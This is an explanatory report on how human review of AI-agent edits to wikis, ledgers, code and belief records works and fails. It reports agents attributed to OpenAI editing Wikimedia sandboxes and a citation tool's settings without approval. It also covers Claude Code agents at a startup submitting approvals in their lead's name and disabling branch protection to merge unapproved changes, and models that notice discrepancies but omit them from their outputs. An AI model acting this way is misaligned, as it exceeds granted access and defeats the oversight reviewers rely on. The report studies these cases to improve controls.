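An alert leaves more work to the editor than a proposal does. For example, an agent might report that a newspaper has announced the death of a little-known chemist. The editor would then open the newspaper, judge whether it is reliable, and write the sentence. This avoids one common form of rubber-stamping, in which an editor approves a finished sentence without reading its source. However, an editor who receives too many false alerts may start to ignore them.

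### The edits the Wikimedia Foundation attributes to OpenAI

On 5 October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation reported that agents it believes OpenAI operated had edited several of its wikis. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the Foundation's statement at length. Nobody had sought approval for the agents as bots. None of the edits appeared on pages that general readers see, and almost all were tests in sandboxes, which are pages set aside for practice.

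A few more worrying edits changed the settings of a citation tool, which the Foundation believes the agents may have intended to use to fetch data from other websites. Agents also tried and failed to do this through Etherpad, a note-taking service that the Foundation hosts. They also made millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage of a data service in May. The Foundation found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data.

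Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment, so the attribution rests on the Foundation's own investigation, which the Foundation described as difficult.

Reviewing article edits would not have prevented any of this. Editions that use FlaggedRevs typically apply it only to articles, so edits to a sandbox or a tool's settings would have bypassed the queue. The agents were apparently using the encyclopedia's servers for other tasks, not trying to improve or damage it. An organisation that limits an agent to proposing changes to its knowledge base should also restrict the agent's access to configuration pages, practice areas and linked tools.

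### Do lessons about vandals apply to agents?

German Wikipedia's two-hour wait reflects how quickly a large group of volunteers can screen edits for vandalism and obvious mistakes. Checking a stream of fluent edits against their sources could take them much longer. A reviewer may need ten seconds to reject an insult but ten minutes to discover that an edit slightly misstates a cited report. If reviewers spent only ten seconds on each edit, the queue would stay short, but they would miss many of an agent's errors.

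Edit counts are also a less reliable basis for trust when the editor is an agent. A person who makes 300 acceptable edits on German Wikipedia has spent many hours on them and probably learned the rules. An agent making one edit a minute would reach 300 in five hours. Its operator could then change the model or rewrite its instructions, and the account would keep its trusted status. It would be safer to trust an agent with one kind of edit after someone has checked a sample against the sources, and to withdraw that trust when the model or its instructions change.

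Much of the opposition to FlaggedRevs came from the fear that newcomers would give up if their edits did not appear at once. That concern doesn't apply to agents, so in this respect an organisation can hold their edits for review more easily than it can hold people's. The reviewers can still lose interest, especially if they volunteered to write an encyclopedia and end up checking footnotes added by an agent.

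A company also has more control over its own agents than Wikipedia has over other people's, because it chooses their tools and credentials. Wikipedia has to let strangers edit and often cannot tell which of them are programs, so its approval process binds only operators who choose to apply. But a company usually has far fewer people looking at each page. If it lets agents write directly and relies on colleagues to revert mistakes, an error in a seldom-read entry may survive as long as a Wikipedia hoax.

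When errors last this long, it can be worth holding even a good agent's edits for review. Suppose only 1 edit in 100 is bad, but the error would otherwise stay live for a year, or 8,760 hours. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of such errors prevents an average of about 7,000 hours of wrong text per 100 edits. A two-hour wait for review delays the 99 good edits by 198 hours in total, while a 13-day wait delays them by nearly 31,000. If the reviewer only glances at each edit and catches 5 per cent of the errors, the review prevents only about 440 hours of wrong text.

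## Do approval rules for software changes and ledgers prevent errors?

Banks and software companies often have to show an auditor that nobody approves their own changes. This rule is a form of segregation of duties, which is largely a protection against fraud. A clerk who can both add a supplier and pay its invoices could invent a supplier and collect the money. If a colleague has to approve the payment, the clerk must first deceive or recruit that colleague.

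Companies also expect the rule to catch honest mistakes, which requires more of the approver. A dishonest clerk may decide not to steal simply because somebody else will look at the payment, but a typing error stays in the entry unless the approver notices it.

### Change advisory boards

In many large organisations, a change advisory board has to approve changes to live systems, such as a new version of a bank's payment software. Its members usually come from outside the team that wrote the change. The board assesses each request, sets its priority and schedules it.

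The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, examined more than a million changes that firms made to their live systems in 2019. Most of its figures came from 23 banks, insurers and other firms. The FCA's *Implementing Technology Change* (2021) reports that 1.6 per cent of all changes led to an incident, such as a service interruption. For major changes, which a firm considers high-risk or high-impact, the figure was 3.8 per cent. Excluding major changes would lower the overall figure to about 1.4 per cent.

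Review boards were one of the main controls on major changes, and they approved more than 90 per cent of the changes they reviewed. At some firms the board rejected no changes all year. The FCA questioned how much assurance such boards provide and suggested that many work more like "flight control", coordinating changes instead of checking whether each one is safe.

As with individual reviewers, you can infer very little about a board's catch rate from its approval rate. Suppose a board rejected 10 of every 100 major changes, all 10 would have failed, and 3.8 per cent of the 90 it approved did fail. It would have caught 10 of about 13.4 bad changes, or 75 per cent, while a board that approved all 100 would have caught none. Boards can also prevent failures without rejecting anything, for example when a team improves its plan because it expects hard questions at the meeting.

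Firms send boards the riskiest changes, so the higher failure rate of major changes doesn't show that boards are useless. People at the FCA's workshops blamed the failures on the complexity of major changes and the difficulty of splitting them up. Measuring what a board contributes would require knowing how often the same changes would have failed without it.

Emergency changes come closest to such a comparison, because firms put them through shortened checks. Of these changes, 1.5 per cent led to a new incident, slightly less than the average for all changes. But firms often make emergency changes to repair something already broken, and the FCA points out that they may then count further trouble as part of the existing incident.

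Firms that had governed changes the same way for more than a year had proportionally fewer incidents than firms with newer arrangements. Staff may follow rules better once they know them well. But firms are also likely to rewrite their rules after a serious failure, so newer rules would be associated with more incidents even if they had no effect.

### Approval from outside the team

DORA, a research programme that surveys people who build and run software, found in 2019 that requiring approval from someone outside the team, such as a board or a senior manager, slowed delivery. It found no evidence that a more formal approval process was associated with a lower share of failed changes.

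DORA suggests that slow approval can add risk, because teams save up their changes and release them in larger batches. Suppose each change has a 2 per cent chance of containing a fault. A team that releases changes one at a time can usually tell which one caused a problem. If the team waits for a monthly board meeting and releases 20 changes together, the release has a 33 per cent chance of containing at least one fault, and the team may have to search all 20 to find it. Reverting the release also removes the changes that worked. Batching doesn't change the expected number of faults, but each one takes longer to find and causes more disruption. An agent that puts 20 unrelated edits into one proposal creates the same problem.

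The survey data supported this explanation, and the FCA found that firms with smaller, more frequent releases had fewer problems. However, those firms also tended to have more automation and less old technology, either of which could explain the difference.

The DORA result is also only a correlation. An organisation with fragile systems may have set up a board because its changes kept failing, and DORA notes that organisations often respond to instability by adding approvals. Its board could then prevent many failures and still leave it reporting as many as other organisations. The finding about delay is easier to accept, since waiting for a committee takes time whatever state the systems are in. A better test of the effect on failures would follow the same organisations before and after they introduced a board, as Tran and colleagues did with Wikipedia editions.

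TechTarget reports that in DORA's 2025 survey, the use of AI coding tools was no longer associated with slower delivery but was still associated with less stable software.

### Peer review with automated checks

DORA recommends that a colleague on the same team approve each change during development, with automated tests also checking it. The colleague's approval satisfies segregation of duties, and the colleague knows the code better than a distant committee. Monitoring helps the team find and correct the faults that get through. A committee can still coordinate teams and settle larger questions, such as whether to launch early and accept more risk.

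Some automated checks can block a change even after a reviewer has approved it. DORA's *Accelerate* (2019) gives the example of software that rejects any change that would raise computing costs above a set limit. A furniture company could similarly block any price change of more than 20 per cent until a manager confirms it. The rule would stop a €349 desk from being repriced at €37.90, but it would allow a rise to €379 taken from the wrong country's price list, so somebody would still have to check the list.

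Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), in *Priced, not passed*, compared how well fixed rules and AI agents find errors in accounts. They generated a year of invoices, ledgers and tax filings for fictional Brazilian companies and planted defects in them. They then priced each audit by its mistakes, charging the expected fine for a missed defect and 250 reais for the time someone would spend on a false alarm.

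In the first test, agents could run a program of fixed rules whenever they liked. In 38 to 42 per cent of runs, they used up their 60 tool calls without reporting anything, even though a stray file had revealed which kinds of defect to look for. In the next version, the rules ran automatically before the agent started, which improved the results. A more complete set of rules did better still without any agent. On clean documents, its mistakes cost an average of 108 reais per company, compared with 5,699 for the best agent. On badly scanned documents, the averages were closer, at 4,937 reais for the rules and 5,986 for the agent, because the software misread some of the pages.

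Combining an agent's findings with those of the stronger rules added 9 real defects and 123 false alarms. The rules had an advantage because the researchers had decided what could go wrong in the fictional world used for the test. But the rules were brittle. When a delivery stamp gave the month as a word, they missed all 15 defects that depended on it, while the agent found them all.

### Draft entries, posted entries and reversals

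Accounting software commonly separates proposing a change from making it. A draft entry does not affect account balances until someone posts it to the ledger. In many companies, one employee enters a transaction and another approves it for posting. *AccountAgent* (2026) describes an AI accounting system that enforces this separation through access rights, so no single role can both record and approve a transaction. An agent that can create drafts but cannot post them has a propose-only permission.

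When a posted entry turns out to be wrong, accountants normally leave it in place, post a reversing entry that cancels the original amounts, and then post the correct entry. For example, if an agent reads a €379 delivery bill as €3,790 and the approver doesn't notice, an accountant who later finds the error would reverse the €3,790 entry and post a new one for €379.

| Entry | Delivery costs | Owed to the carrier |
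|---|---|---|
| 28 March: wrong bill | +€3,790 | +€3,790 |
| 4 April: reversing entry | −€3,790 | −€3,790 |
| 4 April: correct bill | +€379 | +€379 |
| **Balance** | **€379** | **€379** |

The balances are now right, and the ledger still contains the mistake and its correction, so an auditor can follow what happened. But if the company has already reported its March results, those results overstate delivery costs by €3,411, and the April results will understate them by the same amount. If the company paid the bill before 4 April, it also has to get €3,411 back from the carrier.

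### Citigroup's $81 trillion credit

In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. The Financial Times explained how it happened in a report carried by The Irish Times, *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025). A check for possible sanctions violations had blocked four payments, totalling $280, to an account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared them, but they remained stuck in the system, so the technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field on that screen was pre-filled with 15 zeros, which the employee was supposed to delete but didn't.

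A second employee assigned to check the transaction also missed the error. The bank processed the payment at the start of the next business day. Ninety minutes later a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances, and the bank reversed the payment within hours. No money left Citigroup, which said its other controls would have stopped any funds from leaving the bank.

Unlike a wrong but plausible desk price, this error was visible in the entry itself, so the checker could have found it without another document. An automatic limit on the amount would have stopped it. The employee who found it was looking at balances, where an error of this size stands out even if nobody reads the entry that caused it.

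One failure is not enough to estimate how often the second check works, because errors that a checker stops rarely become news. An internal report counted ten cases that year in which Citigroup processed a wrong amount of $1 billion or more but recovered it, down from 13 the year before. In each case, the wrong amount had got past whatever checks came before processing. Banks do not have to report such near misses to regulators, so nobody can compare Citigroup's record with other banks'.

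A reversing entry is enough to fix a mistaken payment only while the money is still inside the bank. In 2020 Citigroup mistakenly sent $900 million to creditors of the cosmetics company Revlon, and a court ruled that those who had refused to return the money could keep it. An appeals court reversed that decision in September 2022, according to Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022). A company that lets an agent prepare payments would therefore benefit from leaving some time between posting and sending them, so that a balance check can catch errors the approver missed.

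### How well AI keeps books

An agent that keeps a ledger starts each month from the previous month's balances, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows. Penrose, an AI research company, tested this in 2025 with AccountingBench, which used a year of financial data from a real software company. AI models closed the books month by month, and Penrose compared their results with a human accountant's.

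Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025) reports that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1 per cent of the accountant's after the first month, but were later off by more than 15 per cent, or about half a million dollars. Models sometimes recorded transactions before they had understood the source data, and then had trouble correcting them. Once the books contained errors, the models became confused, stopped trying to fix them and added more.

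Those models are now old. Newer tests use current models but cover shorter stretches of work. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 tasks written by accountants, such as reconciling two sources or posting a supplier's bills. Each task was set at one of ten fictional companies at the end of a particular month. Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4 per cent of the grading criteria on average.

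The models were also inconsistent. Each one attempted every task eight times. Muse Spark 1.1 got 21.5 per cent of the tasks fully right at least once, the highest share of any model, but no model got more than 2.6 per cent right all eight times. A reviewer therefore cannot assume that an agent will handle a routine entry correctly just because it did so last month.

Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* adds that a model may spot a discrepancy early and then omit it from the final journal entry or contradict it. A reviewer who sees only the draft entry would not know that the agent had noticed the discrepancy. Requiring the agent to submit a list of unresolved discrepancies with each draft might help, although the agent could omit them from the list too.

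Other results are more favourable. DualEntry, an accounting-software company, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 82.2 per cent on its 101 short accounting tasks. Digits, which sells a competing product, found that leading 2026 models categorised 2,000 transactions better than outsourced human accountants. Both companies profit from the use of AI in accounting, and neither test required a model to keep working for several months on records that contained its own earlier mistakes. Nobody appears to have published such a test for the newest models.

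Public Accountant describes a Stanford–MIT study in which accountants who used AI bookkeeping software finished their month-end accounts 7.5 days sooner, with no loss of quality. Part of the benefit of having a person involved may come from the monthly close. If an accountant checks the ledger against the bank statements and corrects it before the next month begins, the agent starts from sound balances, and errors have less time to build up.

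### Approvals that an agent submitted

All these controls depend on the name on an approval being that of the person who decided. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) examined whether this was true at Bashi AI, a London startup whose software helps lenders analyse borrowers. Manji is its technical lead and works with two software engineers. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an outside examination of how well a company protects its clients' data, and planned to use its pull-request approvals as evidence.

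Bashi AI's rule required a passing automated test and an approval from an account other than the author's before a change could enter the main branch. From 3 to 16 October 2026, developers and agents merged 263 pull requests into that branch, not counting routine updates by a bot, and all 263 met the rule. But Manji ran many Claude Code sessions through a personal GitHub account, and one of their jobs was to submit approvals.

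| Account that gave the valid approval | Pull request opened from | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's | The lead's account | 185 |
| An engineer's | An engineer's account | 7 |
| The lead's, submitted by an agent | An engineer's account, with signs of agent work | 57 |
| The lead's, submitted by an agent | An engineer's account, without such signs | 14 |

For the 71 merges (27 per cent) in the last two rows, the only valid approval was one an agent had submitted in Manji's name. For 57 of these, an agent had also helped make the change. Yet GitHub's history shows one person's work approved by another person.

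GitHub records which account approved a change, which version it approved, and when. It records the same thing whether Manji reads a colleague's change, decides to accept it and tells an agent to submit the approval, or the agent reviews and accepts the change without asking. The saved logs of the agents' sessions show that an agent issued the command, but not whose decision it was carrying out. Manji says that both kinds of approval happened and that nobody noted which was which. The 71 merges therefore do not prove that there were 71 approvals without a human decision, and the actual number can no longer be determined.

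The other 192 merges may not have had purely human reviews either. One engineer told Manji that agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the reviews before the engineer checked their findings and made the decision.

A record that shows only that a change was approved also omits any conditions the reviewer set. In October an engineer approved two changes on the condition that someone correct a figure first. GitHub counted both as ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged through the lead's account with the figure still wrong. Manji concludes that a reviewer with a condition should request changes and withhold approval until the author has made them.

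### Agents that could switch off the gate

Manji's account had administrator rights, so the agents that used it could change the rule as well as approve under it. On 25 September one session extended the rule to administrators. About an hour later another session lifted it, and agents merged nine pull requests before restoring it. On 29 September a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the number ten seconds later. Over the next two days agents repeatedly suspended the rule for single merges, under an emergency procedure the team had recorded.

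From 28 September to 2 October, 18 of 59 merges had no prior approval. After 3 October nobody suspended the approval or test requirement, and the software applied the rule to every merge into the main branch. The software enforced the rule whenever it was on, but a credential with permission to turn it off could still be used to do so.

Manji recommends giving every agent its own account and letting only people change the protection settings. On GitHub, the permission that lets an agent open a pull request also lets it submit a review, so the approval rule must also count only approvals from people. A team can do this with a file that names the people responsible for the code and a setting that requires one of them to approve. Agents must not have access to those people's credentials, because an agent could use them to approve its own changes.

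Bashi AI had not made these changes three days after the study ended, so they were still untested there. The study covers one startup with three engineers, and its author directed the agents and chose which incidents to record. It did not compare fault counts in the 71 changes and the others, so it shows a weakness in the evidence for review but not how much harm followed.

Separate accounts would show who approved a change, but not how carefully they reviewed it. Both engineers at Bashi AI said their reviews had mattered when they tested a change against something outside the diff. One ran an agent's new test five times and saw it fail three times, although the automated check had passed. The same engineer said that reapproving an unchanged diff after a routine update took "close to zero effort", and GitHub records that approval the same way as one given after careful testing.

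## What changes when the record states what people believe?

A reviewer can check the price of a desk against a price list, but no single document settles a claim such as "most customers would pay extra for two-day delivery". Belief documents consist largely of claims like this. Examples include the assumptions behind a team's plan, a living review that researchers update as new studies appear, and a forecast log that gives each prediction a probability. An agent's memory file, where it notes lessons for later sessions, and a wiki that an agent compiles from articles and reports are also belief documents.

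*Memory as Metabolism* (2026) describes a cluster of designs for personal wikis that appeared in April 2026, including one by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In these designs, the agent answers questions from pages it has already compiled instead of searching the original documents each time. Agents also have direct write access in Qing Claw, a system described in *Knowledge Compounding* (2026). When the wiki can't answer a question, one agent searches the web and another merges the results into the page, overwriting the old version. In one trial, they added six facts about the programmer Peter Steinberger, and the next question needed no search. Reusing stored facts saves work, but the agents would have reused a wrong fact just as readily.

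Programmers can run tests on a codebase, and accountants can draw up a trial balance, which shows whether debits equal credits. These checks find some errors automatically, though they miss many. A belief document has no comparable check, and its errors become apparent slowly, as outcomes become known. Suppose a team's 90 per cent forecasts come true 75 per cent of the time. After ten independent forecasts have resolved, which may take years, there is still about a one in four chance that nine or ten came true and the team looks well calibrated.

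A reviewer may also have to reject a true sentence. In an example of Agno's propose mode, a user lets the agent save a tip about a networking problem but not "I fixed my bug by restarting my computer". The restart did fix the bug, but the user doesn't consider it a useful general lesson.

### Drift through small edits

A record of what people believe can become wrong through a series of edits that each look acceptable. Suppose an agent edits the furniture company's list of assumptions to keep it short and readable, and a reviewer approves each of these changes.

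| Month | Text |
|---|---|
| January | In a survey of 40 customers, 22 said they might pay extra for two-day delivery. |
| March | Over half of the customers surveyed said they might pay extra for two-day delivery. |
| May | Most customers would pay extra for two-day delivery. |
| July | Customers want two-day delivery and will pay for it. |

Each version plausibly shortens the one before. But the July text omits the size of the survey and the word "might", and now makes a claim about all customers. The July diff shows only the May and July versions, so the reviewer would have to look up the survey to see how much the text now differs from it.

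*SKILL-KD* (2026) documents this kind of drift in the written instructions that agents keep for themselves. In one case, an agent repeatedly edited a rule for extracting numbers from documents, relying only on the latest evidence each time. Some examples required leaving out units or symbols, while others required keeping a currency symbol. In other cases, many tested edits were correct individually but filled the instructions with incidental details, or an edit overwrote something useful.

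A second agent fixed this by consolidating the rules, using the links from them to earlier examples. It separated the two number cases into two stable rules and reduced another overgrown set to 6 rules and 522 words. It could do this only because the system had kept those links. Consolidation is also risky, because in the DELEGATE-52 tests models often damaged a document when they reorganised it.

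Confidence can drift in the same way. An agent that adds two percentage points after each encouraging report raises the stated confidence in a claim from 60 to 90 per cent in 15 edits. The increase may be justified if the reports are independent, but not if they all repeat one survey.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Bayes' rule gives the correct size of an update. It is simplest in odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

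new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true / probability of the evidence if it is false).

Suppose the team gives the delivery claim a 50 per cent chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 1. The survey result is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so the odds rise to 3 to 1. A month later, a trade magazine reports the survey without naming it. The agent mistakes the article for new evidence of the same strength and multiplies the odds by three again.

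| Edit | Evidence cited | Odds | Stated confidence | Correct confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | None | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| First edit | Survey | 3 to 1 | 75% | 75% |
| Second edit | Article repeating the survey | 9 to 1 | 90% | 75% |

A conscientious reviewer could open the article, confirm that it supports the claim, check the arithmetic and approve the second edit. Only someone who traced the article back to the survey, and knew that the document had already counted that survey, would notice the error. A second article of this kind would raise the stated confidence to 96 per cent.

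News outlets often repeat the same report. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9 per cent of 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 were near-copies of an article from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample left out many articles that could have matched. Most of the copies came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner, or syndication.

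The researchers then asked language models whether claims about invented people were true, so that the models had little evidence beyond the reports they were given. With one report, Llama 3.2 accepted 6 per cent of the false claims and phi4 accepted 21 per cent. With three identical reports from different outlets, the figures rose to 71 and 90 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 64 to 76 per cent, which could have been chance. When a note explained that the reports were reprints of one story, Gemini accepted none of the false claims, but it also rejected the true ones. It seems to have treated the note as a warning about the claim, when it should have counted the three reports as one.

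These are small or older models. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested newer ones on 2,976 problems in which two sources each issued three reports. The prompt stated how reliable the reports were and how closely those from the same source depended on each other. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but one or two problems. When three reports merely repeated one another, the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them together almost three times the weight of a single report.

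The strongest models can therefore do the calculation when someone tells them how the reports are related. A knowledge base rarely contains that information, and software can recover only part of it. The text-matching program that Metales and colleagues used found 92 per cent of lightly edited reprints but none of the 200 articles that a model had reworded. A program that checked whether a later report contained new names, figures or quotations caught 91 per cent of the reworded articles and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 independent reports. But it caught just 17 per cent of the articles in which journalists had reworked a shared source, because journalists usually add details of their own.

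Counting each source only once is also too simple, because two reports from the same source may each add information. Suppose each report is right 65 per cent of the time and three reports from one source agree. The weights below come from Shao and colleagues, and the last column applies them to a claim initially judged 50 per cent likely to be true.

| Correlation between the reports' errors | Worth of the three, in independent reports | Resulting confidence |
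|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 (pure repeats) | 1.00 | 65% |

Telling Haiku to count each source once made its answers more accurate when the reports were pure repeats. The same instruction made Haiku, Opus and Sol less accurate when the reports were independent. For a belief document, the instruction suits reprints of a press release but would waste information from independent reports, for example two interviews with different customers of the same shop.

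### Errors that agents reread

An agent that consults its own notes can mistake an old error for an established fact. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) reports on game-playing agents that wrote down what they learned. One recorded that it could not reliably stack blocks by placing them and should throw them instead. The belief was false, and after the researchers deleted it from the agent's memory file, the agent built taller towers. Deleting a useful technique from another agent's file made that agent perform worse, so clearing the whole memory is not a good general remedy.

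A note that states a false belief can prevent the agent from discovering its mistake. An agent that believes placing an object doesn't work will keep throwing it, and so never sees placing succeed. *Belief Memory* (2026) calls this self-reinforcing error, and proposes storing several possible explanations with probabilities instead of one conclusion. For example, if a call to an online service fails, the agent might record that the service may be broken or may only be limiting how often it accepts requests. The agent then has a reason to try again. *KEEPER* (2026) describes how false claims already in a memory can survive when an agent rewrites it.

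Deleting a false rule may not be enough either, because an agent can infer it again from records of its own actions. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe this cycle in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. A stored rule leads an agent to act in a certain way, the software records those actions, and the agent later infers the same rule from the records. They compared agents that stored the lessons they inferred with agents that kept only the records and inferred new lessons for each task. Discarding the lessons after each task gave better results in all four settings. In simulated household tasks, Llama-4-Scout succeeded 54.7 per cent of the time when it discarded them and 26.7 per cent when it kept them. For the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, the figures were 96.0 and 92.7 per cent. The comparison doesn't prove that recurring errors caused the difference, since stored lessons could also hurt by being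 too general for the next task.

When several agents share a memory, one agent's error can spread to the others. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran teams of six agents that read from and wrote to a common store. They then asked another model questions that it could answer only from that store. When the store held a false claim with nothing contradicting it, the model repeated the claim 97 to 99 per cent of the time. When the store also held the true claim, the model gave only the false answer 15 per cent of the time, although it sometimes gave both. All the facts were fictional, so the model could not check them against what it already knew.

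The researchers also tested rules for deciding which claims to admit. Rules that required two independent sources admitted 12 to 31 per cent of false claims and only 5 to 13 per cent of true ones, because many true claims had only one source. A rule based on the type of source admitted 12 to 16 per cent of false claims and 13 to 48 per cent of true ones, but it failed when a false copy carried an official label. Even a rule that used complete information about which sources had copied others admitted most false claims that two sources had stated independently. Identifying copies prevents double counting, but somebody still has to judge whether the original source is right.

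When agents reread the shared memory, they mostly added agreement with what was already there. When the researchers stopped a team running on Claude Opus 5 from reading it, the team put forward 2.2 claims per run instead of 8.3, but the number of false claims that entered the memory hardly changed. A reviewer who counts supporting statements could mistake the extra claims for confirmation. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that drew on the same material accepted a rumour more than half the time, even when a judge with access to the originals reviewed their conclusions.

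### Community Notes

In Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, volunteers propose short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A note appears publicly only if contributors who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Since September 2025, AI systems have also been able to propose notes, but only people's ratings count, so the AI systems have a propose-only permission with the human contributors as the reviewers.

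Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the core of the scoring method. The software predicts the rating that user *u* gives to note *n* as

*μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ.

*μ* is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and *i*ᵤ is how generously this user rates notes. The product *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ measures how well the note suits the user's viewpoint. In practice, viewpoint mostly follows the political divide between left and right. The software chooses the values that best fit all the ratings. The note's helpfulness score is *i*ₙ, the part of its appeal that neither generosity nor viewpoint explains.

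For example, suppose 80 left-leaning users (*f*ᵤ = −1) and 20 right-leaning users (*f*ᵤ = 1) rate two notes, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful. All the users are equally generous, and *μ* is 0.5.

| | Average rating from the left | Average rating from the right | Overall average | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Note B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

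A simple vote would treat notes A and B alike. The formula attributes all of note A's support to viewpoint (*f*ₙ = −0.5) and gives it no credit, while note B keeps a positive score. The real software also pulls scores towards zero, which lowers the scores of good notes that have few ratings.

### How AI-written notes have done

Li and Bakker, two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built an AI writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that 13.07 per cent of the AI writer's 1,614 notes reached "helpful" status, compared with 18.02 per cent of 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same posts. A smaller share of the AI's notes were rated "not helpful" overall, 1.12 per cent compared with 4.13 per cent of the notes people wrote.

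The comparison puts the AI at an important disadvantage, because X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write at any time. Where a post had both kinds of note, 66 per cent of the human notes came first. The AI's notes received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes, and the scoring method penalises notes with few ratings.

To reduce this problem, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only raters who had rated every note on a post. The AI's notes then scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18. A larger share of them also counted as "helpful", at 2.40 per cent against 1.89, but that difference could have been due to chance. Both shares are low because the recalculation left each note with few ratings. Li and Bakker were evaluating their own system, though they published its code and X publishes the ratings.

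*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of notes reaching "helpful" status each day rose by 86.0 per cent after AI writers arrived. All the authors belong to the Community Notes team at SpaceXAI, which runs the feature and built its largest AI writer. The figure compares the four weeks before 1 September 2025 with the four weeks before 20 September 2026 and includes notes written by people. Other things may have changed in that year, such as the number of volunteers or misleading posts.

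Even so, AI writers probably account for much of the growth. In June 2026 the team's own writer produced 52 per cent of all "helpful" notes. Of the posts with a "helpful" note, 42 per cent had no note proposed by a person. The team takes this as a sign that people were satisfied with the AI's note, but people might not have written one anyway.

### Do many raters catch what one reviewer misses?

Ten raters are more likely than one to include somebody who notices a false statement, but on Community Notes one objection against nine favourable ratings would probably not stop the note. Giving every rater a veto would stop more errors, but it would also block many good notes. If each rater independently objected to 5 per cent of good notes by mistake, ten raters with vetoes would block about 40 per cent of them.

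The scoring method is better suited to catching slant, because raters with opposing views notice different kinds of unfairness. It offers less protection against an error that both sides overlook, such as a plausible figure that the cited report doesn't contain, and adding more raters doesn't help if none of them opens the report.

The ratings in Li and Bakker's study fit this concern. Raters who criticised a note could give reasons. They were less likely to call the AI's notes biased or poorly sourced than human-written notes, but about as likely to call them incorrect (24.0 per cent for the AI's notes and 22.6 per cent for human-written ones). They also found the AI's notes unnecessary more often, for example because the AI had taken a joke literally. These reasons record what raters believed, so they can't reveal errors that nobody noticed.

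Rated helpfulness is different from accuracy, although the two probably overlap. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Allen and colleagues, which found that 97 per cent of the notes it examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. That is reassuring, but the study covered one topic with many authoritative sources, and it was done before AI began writing notes.

The gap could widen as AI writers learn what raters like. Li and colleagues, including members of X's own team, warned of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write persuasive and apparently neutral notes that are wrong. X's writer now uses a model that the company trained on what people had found helpful. It also has filters, including one that compares a post's pictures and video with screenshots of the cited sources. Regular expert checks of a random sample of published notes would show whether accuracy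 was keeping up with the ratings.

X has also tried Collaborative Notes, which an AI drafts and then revises after publication in response to raters' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, University of Washington, 2026) found that the last version was usually better than the first. Even so, only 1.8 per cent of these notes reached "helpful" status, compared with 14.1 per cent of other AI-written notes and 9.0 per cent of human ones. The collaborative notes received fewer ratings, and most were on posts that nobody else had written a note for.

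Only 40.9 per cent of the people who rated the first version of a note also rated the second, and 21.7 per cent rated the fifth. Most reviewers of a late version had therefore not rated the first, which is why drift goes unnoticed in a record of what people believe. De and colleagues suggest notifying earlier raters when a note changes.

A small team can't use the formula, which needs many ratings from each person to estimate viewpoints. It can still send a proposed change to the colleague most likely to disagree with it. The team can also record a disagreement that remains, whereas X shows no note if raters stay divided. For example, the record could state that sales thinks a claim is 80 per cent likely to be true and finance thinks it is 40 per cent likely.

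### What to record, and when to reread it

A reviewer can detect double counting only if the document shows what each stated confidence level is based on. An entry for the delivery claim might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Most customers would pay extra for two-day delivery |
| Confidence | 75%, up from 50% |
| Original evidence | January survey: 22 of 40 customers said they might pay |
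| Repeats of that evidence | Trade magazine article, March |
| Added by the agent | The 40 customers are typical, and those who "might" pay would |
| Evidence against | None found; last search in June |
| Next full review | October |

This entry lets a reviewer see that the article adds nothing and that the claim depends on an assumption the agent made. If the survey turns out to be flawed, the team can also find every claim that relied on it. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* recommends a similar record, showing which evidence supports each conclusion and which connections an agent added.

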